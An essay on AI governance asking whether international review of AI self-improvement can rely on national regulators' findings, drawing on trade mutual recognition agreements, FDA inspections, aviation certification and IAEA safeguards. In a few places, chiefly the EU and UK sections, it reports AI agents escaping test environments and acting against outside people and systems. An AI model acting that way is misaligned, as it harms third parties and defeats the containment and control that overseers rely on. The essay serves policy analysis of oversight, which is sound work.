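# Whether international review of AI self-improvement can rely on national regulators' findings

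## What national regulators find about AI self-improvement, and what relying on them means

AI self-improvement means AI systems doing a substantial part of the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. It is also called recursive self-improvement (RSI) or automated AI research. A model writes code, runs experiments or devises training methods for its successor. If the successor is better at this work, it does more of it in the next round. This doesn't require a program that rewrites itself while it runs. The process takes place in ordinary companies with staff and data centres, where people may do anything from nearly all of the work to nearly none.

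By late 2026 AI was doing a significant part of this work, but far from all of it. OpenAI's June proposals for US federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), described "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in current systems. In November the company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

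Suppose states agreed to allow AI self-improvement work only under approved conditions. National authorities would do most of the inspecting, because they have legal power over the companies and data centres on their territory. An international body or a rival government would then assess their findings, and this assessment is called international review. Reliance is the weight a reviewer gives to another authority's finding in place of some or all of its own checking.

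### Findings, approvals and conditions

A finding is a conclusion by a state's regulator or testing institute that a project meets, or fails, a stated condition. For example, a regulator might find that the agents in a data centre cannot open a connection to the internet. That claim is true or false, and a second examiner with the same access could show that the first one got it wrong. An approval is a decision that the project may go ahead. It is normally based on one or more findings, but it also involves a judgement about how much risk to accept and for what benefit. Two governments could therefore agree on every finding and still disagree about whether the project should proceed.

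A regulator overseeing self-improvement could be asked to rule on at least four conditions:

- How much of the research is automated. The regulator would compare the work AI systems do without people against some ceiling, using task records, code histories and logs of computer use.
- What capabilities result. Evaluators would test the models that come out of the loop for skill at, say, cyberattack or weapons design, and perhaps also measure how fast that skill is growing.
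- How well the developer contains the systems. This covers whether AI agents can reach outside networks, passwords or copies of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- Whether people can halt the work. Someone needs the authority to stop a training run, the knowledge to see when to do so, and a mechanism that works when they use it.

Capability testing is the most developed of these. On the extent of automation, OpenAI concedes that policymakers "currently lack reliable ways to measure progress" toward recursive self-improvement, and it wants the US government to treat the gap as urgent. Self-improvement also poses its own difficulty because it changes the system the regulator has examined. A finding about the model that ran the laboratory's experiments in March may be of little use to a reviewer assessing the one that runs them in June, so a useful finding needs a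 date, a named system and a rule for when it lapses.

### What national bodies can do today

None of the main national authorities has a published power to approve AI self-improvement as such. Their powers cover related matters and vary considerably in strength.

The United States does its civilian testing through a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most writers still call it CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations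 of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The remit contains no power of approval and no mention of self-improvement. Foreign readers of the centre's findings are likely to notice that its remit also includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

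CAISI has done a fair amount within those limits. New agreements in May 2026 let it evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. All this is relevant to the capabilities condition, but it tells a reviewer very little about how a laboratory organises its own research.

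President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a classified channel. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI development or release. Officials finalized the resulting framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

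Congress could go further than the president has. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, none of them law as of early December. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before the release of an advanced model. They say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does, though the executive order provides no legal basis for any such practice. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to AI self-improvement. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could order a company to limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would be enough to ban fully automated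 AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they think is very late.

OpenAI would give CAISI a stronger fact-finding role but no veto. Under its June blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI would only recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has an interest in this arrangement because it would be among the companies evaluated. But it accepts that tests triggered by release may miss what happens between releases, so it proposes that assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine progress toward RSI, highly capable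 internal deployments and the monitoring around them. An international reviewer dealing with such a system would receive findings but no approval decisions, and might learn that a project had failed a condition but was lawfully continuing.

CAISI has few resources for any of these roles. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent head, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which two former officials said was new. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect that closeness to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The story also describes a halt in publishing research, and in August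 members of Congress began asking why reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped appearing. Some publishing has continued, however. NIST lists recent guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on evaluating the uplift that AI gives its users is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

There are plans to fix this. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, asks for at least $84 million a year and for CAISI guidelines on the risks of rapid capability improvement. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House has turned to private auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,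 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire them by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor's report to a company counts as a national finding in the sense used here only if a public authority examines it and adopts the conclusion.

California has binding law on frontier AI, while the federal government mostly has agreements. SB 53, the state's 2025 statute, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents. SB 53 also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments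 of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement is relevant to self-improvement, which takes place inside the laboratory. However, the summaries contain the developer's own conclusions. California can punish a company for breaking the law, but it does not itself test the models and certify the results.

The European Union has the strongest powers of any of these jurisdictions. Its AI Act sets a separate tier of duties for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, supervised by the European Commission's AI Office. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and nineteen other places that host no frontier developer, and found no binding duty outside the EU on a model developer to evaluate its model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models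 itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* A provider does not need the Commission's permission before it trains or releases a model, and the Commission's main powers apply afterwards.

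Whether those powers cover internal testing is in dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed during 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it keeps testing in real-world conditions within the law. An agent that escapes its test environment and reaches someone else's computer does not clearly fit either description. The dispute matters for self-improvement because a company could keep its best research model in-house indefinitely and sell only weaker ones. On the broad reading of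 the exemption, the Commission would have no authority over the model doing the research.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is an evaluator rather than a regulator. It tests models by arrangement with their developers and can report its findings to ministers, the company and the public, but it cannot order a project to stop. Its experience shows that examiners can themselves fail to meet the condition of containment. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had acted without permission against people and computer systems outside the test, and it counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Two developers made similar disclosures that month.

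China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversees public-facing AI services. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this registration has worked much like permission to launch, so the Chinese state has more experience than the American one in deciding which models may go on sale. But the measures do not apply to organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory automating its own research would seem to be exempt.

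Chinese experts have pointed to weaknesses in checking. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report co-led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, used public information to assess 24 countries. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. The report recommends that countries coordinate verification so that others can check safety commitments and track them over time. It states that its conclusions represent no country's position, so it is poor evidence of what Beijing would accept.

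Most of these powers begin when a developer offers a model to the public. That made sense when people worried about harm caused by users. Self-improvement happens earlier, on models that may never go on sale, where the existing powers are weakest. A government that tests a model may also lack the power to act on the result. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body there without that power.

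### Four degrees of reliance

How much a reviewer's opinion should change when a national regulator reports that a project passed depends chiefly on how often that regulator passes projects that should fail. Suppose, hypothetically, that four in five projects meet the containment condition and the regulator passes 95 percent of those. If it also passes half of the projects that don't meet the condition, a project that passed has about an 88 percent chance of meeting it. If it passes only 5 percent of the bad projects, the chance is nearly 99 percent. If it passes 95 percent of them, the chance is 80 percent, the same as before the inspection. The reviewer seldom knows the rate of false passes, and the possible policies differ mainly in how they handle that uncertainty.

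- Acceptance. The reviewer treats the national finding as settled and does not repeat the work. Governments do this for product tests and factory inspections under mutual recognition agreements, treaties by which each side accepts specified tests, inspections or certificates made by the other. The reviewer takes the low rate of false passes on trust, or on the strength of checks made before the treaty came into force.
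- Use as input to an independent conclusion. The reviewer takes the regulator's records and measurements, tests enough of them against evidence of its own, and reaches its own judgement about the project. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats national accounts of nuclear material this way.
- Acceptance conditional on an audit of the regulator. Here the reviewer examines the regulator's staff, methods, independence and past cases, and accepts its findings for as long as the audit is satisfactory. International aviation and the oversight of financial auditors offer models. The audit is an attempt to estimate the rate of false passes directly.
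- None. The reviewer leaves the finding out of account and uses what it can learn for itself, including by national technical means: its own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Arms control between rivals has leaned heavily on these.

A reviewer can decide separately how to treat each finding. It might accept a British result on a model's cyber capabilities, send its own people to check containment, and ignore a finding about human control that is based on interviews with the company's managers. It can also rely on a finding but give no weight to the approval based on it, because the approval includes another government's view of acceptable risk. These choices also affect what access the reviewer needs. Independent checking requires access to the project, which developers will resist on grounds of secrecy, whereas auditing the regulator mainly requires access to its files, though these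 may contain the same secrets.

No international review of findings about AI self-improvement exists as of December 2026. The closest thing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers that has published shared practices and open questions about measurement. OpenAI would like the network to become a way to check agreed safeguards. The British and American institutes have also tested models jointly. But no treaty requires any of these testers to submit findings to the others, and when a government keeps its tests or their results unpublished, other states have nothing to accept, verify or reject.

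## The case for accepting other countries' findings: mutual recognition agreements

An international reviewer could accept a competent national regulator's findings and put its own effort elsewhere. The main reason to do so is that few people have the skills for this work, such as judging whether a laboratory has really contained its AI agents, and AI companies compete with governments to hire them. If ten governments each examined the same ten projects, they would carry out a hundred reviews when ten might have been enough. CAISI, for one, would not have enough staff to send a team to every foreign project.

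Duplicate reviews also take time, and findings about self-improvement go out of date quickly. If ten teams worked in sequence for a month each, the model that the first team examined might be out of use before the last team finished. Governments could run the reviews side by side, but then ten teams would need access to the same research code and model weights. As an illustration, if each team had a 2 percent chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent.

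Competent regulators who apply the same test to the same system should also reach the same result, so a repeat adds little, though how little depends on how well the first regulator catches bad projects. Under the assumptions used earlier, a project passed by a regulator that lets through only 5 percent of bad projects has a nearly 99 percent chance of meeting the containment condition. A pass from a second regulator of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would raise this to 99.9 percent, but the second regulator would also wrongly fail one good project in twenty. If the first regulator passes half of the bad projects, the same second check raises the chance from 88 to 99 percent, which is well worth having. In practice, two teams using the same test suite will tend to miss the same faults, so an identical repeat is worth less than these figures suggest.

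Accepting another country's findings is therefore sensible only when its regulator is good. Trade negotiators have spent some thirty years working on how a government can tell good regulators from bad ones, and what it should be able to do if it misjudges one.

### How a mutual recognition agreement works

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) is the most useful example because parts of it worked and others failed. It covers six sectors: telecommunication equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices cause or suffer radio interference), electrical safety, recreational craft, inspections of medicine factories, and medical devices. Draft American press guidance, copied into a forum thread on *MRA US-EU*, put the two-way trade involved at more than $50 billion. The agreement has a framework text with general rules and an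 annex for each sector with specific obligations.

Under the basic bargain, a European laboratory tests a product against American requirements, and the United States accepts the result as it would accept one from an American laboratory. Europe does the same for American laboratories' tests against European requirements. Under Article 4, the agreement does not entail mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations, or recognition that they are equivalent, unless an annex provides for it. Recognising rules as equivalent would go much further, because a product lawful in Munich would then be lawful in Chicago. A government could similarly accept a British measurement of whether an AI laboratory's agents can reach the internet and still apply its own rule about whether they may.

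Each annex first specifies which laws, products and procedures it covers. Each side then names a designating authority, a public body with the power to choose, monitor and suspend laboratories and inspectors. The agreement calls these laboratories and inspectors conformity assessment bodies. When one side proposes a laboratory, the other has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. If the other side contests the laboratory's competence with documented evidence, or asks for 30 more days to check that evidence, the laboratory stays off the list in the meantime.

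If an annex provides for a transition period, listing alone doesn't oblige either side to accept results. The two sides use this period to build confidence in each other's systems, and either can block full operation by documenting that the annex's conditions have not been met. Once an annex is operating, the home authority must have its laboratories audited regularly, and the other side can join these audits if both agree. Each government must give 60 days' notice of relevant changes to its laws, except where safety requires faster action.

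A joint committee runs the agreement. Each side has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, but a government cannot use its vote to prevent the suspension of its own bad laboratories. A government that doubts a foreign laboratory gives its reasons in writing. A committee for the sector has 10 days to resolve the matter, and then the joint committee has 10 more. If the two sides still disagree, the doubting government can have the laboratory suspended. Results from before the suspension normally remain valid, although a regulator can reject them on grounds of health or safety.

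Governments also keep powers outside this procedure. Each side sets its own level of protection. If a regulator finds that a product may endanger people, it can immediately recall the product or ban its import, and has 15 days to tell its counterpart why. A government can suspend its obligations under a whole annex if the other side no longer maintains authorities able to carry out the agreement. The importing government therefore accepts the other side's findings by default but can stop doing so.

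### Why radio equipment worked and electrical safety failed

The telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility annexes went into operation fairly quickly. After the EU formally notified NIST that it had accepted certain American testing bodies, NIST published a list of those that could work under the operational phase. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* records the joint committee's work, and the early decisions include listings of laboratories in these two sectors. The later *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the United States and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein covered telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft, but left out the other three sectors.

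Radio interference is well suited to mutual recognition. Laboratories measure the field a device emits at a set distance and over set frequencies, and they can calibrate their instruments against common references. Mistakes usually cause a nuisance and seldom kill anyone, so a regulator risks little by trusting someone else's measurement. It can also check the result by buying the device in a shop and measuring it again.

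American employers must use electrical equipment that a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" has tested and certified. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, decides which laboratories have that status. The electrical safety annex was supposed to open it to European laboratories. The authorities of the EU member states would prepare each application, including an on-site assessment of the laboratory under OSHA's requirements. OSHA would review the application, then agree or object.

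According to the European Commission (2002), OSHA refused to follow this procedure and insisted that it alone could assess European laboratories on site. Repeated consultations did not settle the matter, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) then suspended all of the EU's obligations under the annex. This is the European account, and OSHA may well have had legal reasons for its position. On that account, the two sides disagreed about who was entitled to judge a laboratory in Germany, not about whether the laboratory could test a power drill. Trade officials had promised a degree of reliance that OSHA, the agency responsible for workers' safety, would not give.

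The Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations that certain products were safe, as the EU does, and argued that the American system was a technical barrier to trade. OSHA sought public comment in October 2008 and rejected the proposal two years later, as reported in Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*. European authorities check these products once they are on the market, while OSHA wants an independent certificate before anyone uses the equipment at work. Either system might protect people adequately, but the European one does not produce the certificate that OSHA requires. AI regulators could face the same problem if one examines a project before work begins and another investigates only after an incident.

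### Medicines: five years of checking the inspectors

The medicines annex covered inspections of good manufacturing practice, the rules on hygiene, equipment, records and quality control in drug factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) that the two sides never fully implemented the 1998 version. American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even when it had a strong record. The medical devices annex, which the FDA says covered quality-system inspections and certain product evaluations, never became fully operational either.

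The second attempt began in September 2014, when the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits of national medicines authorities. The two sides then renegotiated the annex, and the new version came into force on 1 November 2017. EU law sets common requirements for drug inspection but leaves each country some discretion in applying them, so the FDA decided to assess every national authority separately.

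Each assessment started with an EU audit of the authority, which FDA staff observed. The auditors used 78 indicators drawn from an international scheme for cooperation among medicines inspectorates, and watched the authority's inspectors inspect factories. The FDA then did its own assessment, reviewing the country's legislation, conflict-of-interest policies, samples of inspection reports, training records, operating procedures and inventory of factories. To count as "capable", an authority needed legal powers, adequate resources, trained inspectors and the means to act against bad producers, but it did not need to follow the same procedures as the FDA.

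The FDA recognised EU member states in batches. The list in its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* shows that it recognised seven of today's 27 member states on the first day, including France, Italy and Spain. It recognised Germany on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA took five years to assess all 28 countries then in the EU. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the agreement could have been terminated if the FDA had missed the deadline, although the terms allowed some extension if Europe submitted its files late.

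The EU finished assessing the FDA in mid-2017 because it had only one authority to examine. But RAPS's *US-EU Agreement on GMP Inspections Adds 5 More Member States* explained that importers had to keep testing batches of American medicines until the FDA had recognised every member state. *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections* (Brennan, 2019) reported that companies could stop this testing on 12 July, the day after the FDA recognised Slovakia. This requirement gave American industry a reason to want the last few assessments done, including those of countries that make few drugs for the American market.

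The scope of recognition varies by country. Slovakia's covers only factories that make chemically synthesised active ingredients for oral medicines and are dedicated to a single product. Malta's excludes sterile, biological and highly potent products. For the whole EU, the agreement excludes gene and cell therapies, human blood and human tissues, while vaccines for people and medicines derived from plasma have remained under consideration. A government can therefore accept a foreign inspectorate's findings on tablets and keep checking injections itself. An AI agreement could likewise accept an institute's findings on cyber capability but not its findings on containment.

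The FDA and its European counterparts share inspection reports, but each draws its own conclusions from them and reserves the right to inspect any factory at any time. If a European authority acts against a factory, the FDA will rely on the facts that authority found but may choose a different penalty, or none. An AI agreement would need the same division between findings and approvals. The FDA's arrangement with Europe also allows for disagreement about the facts, since two competent teams may see different things on different days. The regulators are supposed to discuss why.

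The FDA's recognition applies only to routine surveillance inspections, which check whether a factory generally follows the rules, and this makes the arrangement harder to copy for AI. Before it approves a particular drug, the agency may also inspect the factory to verify the data in the application and check that the plant can make the drug as promised. As of July 2023, the FDA would use European surveillance reports to help decide whether it needed such an inspection, but it would share and use pre-approval inspections only after each side had thoroughly reviewed the other's programme. A finding that a self-improvement project is ready to start resembles a pre-approval inspection, which the FDA had not yet accepted even from authorities it had spent five years assessing.

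Secrecy was also an obstacle because inspection reports contain trade secrets, and American law had to change to deal with it. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share certain trade secrets with a foreign government without first asking the company, as long as the agency had certified that the government could protect them and had obtained its written commitment to do so. The FDA took both steps for all the EU countries. The secrets in an AI laboratory's training code are probably worth more than those in a tablet factory, and some are of military interest.

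The FDA says duplicate inspections are now the exception. In a statement quoted by the Center for Biosimilars, the agency explained that it could rely on "the expertise of our colleagues" and move its own inspectors to higher-risk countries. This is decent evidence that recognition saves effort, but weaker evidence about safety, because the FDA's account has no figures on how often a factory that passed a European inspection turned out to be bad. The FDA also audited the people who make the findings before it accepted them, so citing the agreement as a model of trust without the five years of work that came before it would be incomplete.

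### The United States and China: the ARJ21 airliner

The United States and the EU are allies with similar legal systems. Civil aviation is a harder test of mutual recognition because the United States has tried to arrange it with China. The aviation authority in the country that developed an aircraft certifies its design. Before airlines in another country can use the aircraft, that country's authority "validates" the certificate, doing varying amounts of its own checking.

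The United States and China signed an *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety* on 20 October 2005. It defines an airworthiness approval as a finding that a design, or an individual product, meets agreed standards. Signing it did not commit either side to accept the other's findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) first had to carry out technical assessments of each other. They would write procedures for reciprocal acceptance only if both agreed that their systems were sufficiently equivalent or compatible in a given specialty. Either government could end the whole agreement with 60 days' notice.

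The assessment centred on the ARJ21, a regional jet with up to 90 seats built by Comac, China's state-owned aircraft maker. From 2010, FAA staff watched the CAAC certify the aircraft under Chinese rules so they could judge how well the CAAC certifies aircraft. The FAA calls this a shadow certification. If the CAAC passed, Comac could apply for American certification, according to FlightGlobal. Shadow certification tests a regulator more thoroughly than reading its procedures and training records, because observers see how it handles problems with an actual design.

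The shadow process did not produce the hoped-for endorsement. The CAAC certified the ARJ21 in December 2014, and the process ended early in 2015 after a year of tension over technical and bureaucratic matters, as Govindasamy and Miller reported for Reuters that October. People close to Comac believed the FAA had stalled, partly for political and economic reasons, and one of them said the CAAC found the Americans too rigid. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through this process, and that Comac planned a later version of the aircraft to meet American standards. Both accounts could be partly true, and neither outsiders nor the Chinese officials who suspected politics had a good way to apportion the blame.

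The two authorities nevertheless agreed on procedures in October 2017, twelve years after the original treaty. The FAA (2017) announced that each could now make use of the other's approvals. How much use depends on the case. According to the FAA (2018), there are three routes:

- Acceptance, which for example applies to certain approved replacement parts.
- Streamlined validation, an administrative approval with no technical review. The importing authority issues it within 35 working days of confirming a complete application and payment.
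- Technical validation, in which the importing authority reviews the design itself. It applies if a project raises any of 15 safety elements, and the review is a full one when the exporting authority submits a type of product for the first time.

The importing authority can dispute how the other side has classified a project, and it controls the plan for the review. Each authority also keeps a list of areas where it wants more technical confidence, and the FAA expected the two lists to differ. So the same rules apply to both authorities, but they need not trust each other equally. Market Monitor's *FAA okays sales of Chinese planes to US, others* reports that the CAAC spoke of "mutual recognition" when the procedures came out, while the FAA stressed that Chinese approval would not automatically let an aircraft fly in the United States. In March 2024 the ARJ21 still had no FAA certificate,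 and its only customer outside China was the Indonesian airline TransNusa, according to Fortune (2024).

This case shows that recognition is slow when the two sides are wary of each other, but not that it is impossible between rivals. Comac expected few foreign sales of the ARJ21, so nobody had a strong reason to finish the work. Chinese airlines have also bought hundreds of Boeing jets, so China has relied heavily on American certification when it wanted the product, though it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 before the FAA did. The case also shows how little a refusal tells anyone when the two sides are wary. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department suspended export licences for several of Comac's suppliers, including the maker of its engines, apparently in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths. It lifted the engine ban some weeks later, Air Data News reported. More recently, China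 has reportedly delayed approving Airbus deliveries while it presses Europe to certify Comac's aircraft, according to AeroTime's *China reportedly slows Airbus approvals amid COMAC certification push in Europe*. Once governments use permissions to bargain, a foreign regulator's approval or refusal may have nothing to do with safety.

### What exists for AI

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a testing body in a country outside the EU to do the work of a European notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the testing body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. This structure is much the same as that of the 1998 agreement, and Article 39 gives the EU a legal basis for adding AI to its trade agreements.

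It would do little for findings about self-improvement. Notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification or built into medical devices or machinery. They have no role under the separate rules for general-purpose models, where developers assess their own models, so a foreign testing body would have no role there either. Article 39 also concerns testing organisations, so it would not oblige the Commission to accept a conclusion by the American or Chinese government. The disputed exemption for research may also put in-house projects outside the Act.

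Government testers do have a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed in December 2025. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The members compare methods and have run joint tests. This is similar to the confidence-building period in a mutual recognition agreement, except that no treaty is due to follow. The network has no list of approved testers and no procedure for challenging a bad result.

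OpenAI wants to build on these institutions. In June 2026 it published *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which envisages a network of capable national institutions that would "establish shared methods, recognize trusted evidence" and so help governments act together. It also announced that it had helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. OpenAI says evaluators should disclose which system they tested and with what tools, how they tried to draw out the model's capabilities, what resources they had, and how they validated the results. A foreign regulator would need at least this information to judge a test it had not run. Appia's assessors would roughly correspond to the laboratories in a trade agreement. Nothing yet corresponds to the designating authority, the public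 body that is responsible for a laboratory's competence and can withdraw its designation.

OpenAI's proposals became more ambitious in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called on its behalf for mandatory rules in the United States and compatible international approaches. He wanted governments to set shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop. Six days later, OpenAI said it was working with other leading developers to create a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the body would be modelled on the self-regulator that oversees American brokers.

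On 21 September, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a plan for international standards that gives prominence to recursive self-improvement. The plan would use AI institutes in ten countries, including Australia, Kenya and India but not China, and CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists three areas the standards could cover. The first is how to measure progress relevant to self-improvement, including how much autonomous research happens inside a company. The second is human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate review by a person. The third is how to classify, track and report incidents on a common scale of severity. An OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover test settings before deployment as well as real-world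 use (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

OpenAI said these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and national governments would decide whether and how to put them into law. This does not in itself prevent recognition, because the 1998 agreement also left each side's law alone. In some ways it helps, since governments that disagree about licensing could still agree on how to count the share of research done by AI. But under the trade agreement, products were tested against national requirements and either met them or did not. With a common measure of automation but no common limit, regulators could compare numbers but would have no finding that a project had passed. Lehane's shared safety bars would supply the limit if governments adopted them, but the September plan leaves that to each government.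 OpenAI is also hardly neutral, since the same post lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal.

### What recognition has depended on

Recognition has worked best where the parties could write down a requirement and get the same test result in different laboratories. Radio interference meets this standard easily. Drug inspection meets it less well, and the FDA compensated by checking the foreign inspectors at length. For AI, tests of specific capabilities such as cyberattack come closest, although results depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model. Containment findings might also become fairly standard, because an examiner can try to break out of the contained environment. There is no agreed measure of how much research an AI laboratory has automated, and it is hard to imagine how a regulator could dependably certify that people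 could halt the work in an emergency.

The regulators also had to want the agreement. The electrical safety annex failed because trade officials had promised that OSHA would delegate a judgement, and OSHA refused. Neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute can approve or block an AI project, so a treaty on self-improvement might require such bodies to accept foreign findings when they have no approval decisions to base on them. Governments would have to decide who can approve or block projects at home before they could agree whose foreign findings to accept.

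Assessing AI regulators might also take too long. The FDA took five years to assess inspectorates in a field that changed slowly. A similar assessment begun now would end in December 2031. By then the methods the assessors had examined would probably be obsolete, and the regulators' staff might have changed several times. A faster process might assess one condition and one institute at a time, as the FDA did when it recognised Slovakia for a single narrow class of factory. The medicines agreement also provides for checks that each authority remains capable, and an agreement on AI would need these checks much more often.

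Medicines regulators inspect large numbers of factories and can learn from the bad ones they miss. Only a handful of companies are likely to run advanced self-improvement projects. This weakens the argument that mutual recognition saves effort, since even a hundred duplicate reviews would be few by the standards of drug inspection. It also gives a reviewer hardly any past cases from which to estimate how often a regulator passes a project it should fail. Wrongly passing one project could also matter far more than one bad batch of tablets.

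The biggest difference is what a government can do when it loses confidence in another country's findings. Trade agreements cover products that cross a border, and all their safeguards rely on that. If American officials stop trusting a European inspection, they can send their own inspectors or refuse the shipment. A self-improvement project sends nothing through customs, so it can continue in another country's data centre while the doubting government objects. If it goes wrong, the damage may spread even if no one has imported the model. States would have to write a replacement for the import ban into the treaty. Under the 1998 rule, a contested laboratory is suspended if the parties cannot agree within 20 days. The treaty could similarly pause a contested project until they agree.

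## The case for building on national findings but verifying them: the IAEA and state nuclear accounts

A government that can't stop a foreign AI project at the border has good reason to check the national regulator's findings before the work starts. On this view, national findings are indispensable but never conclusive, and the government can use them as evidence for its own conclusion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. For more than fifty years, it has started from states' own accounts of this material and then verified them.

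### The legal design

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972) is the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons conclude with the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to an IAEA article on the committee that drafted the model in 1970, the basic idea was that a national organisation in each state would, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards.

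Paragraph 7 requires the state to keep a system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material. The IAEA verifies "findings of the State's system", and its verification must include "independent measurements and observations", so it can't just accept the state's reports. It must also take due account of the technical effectiveness of the state's system.

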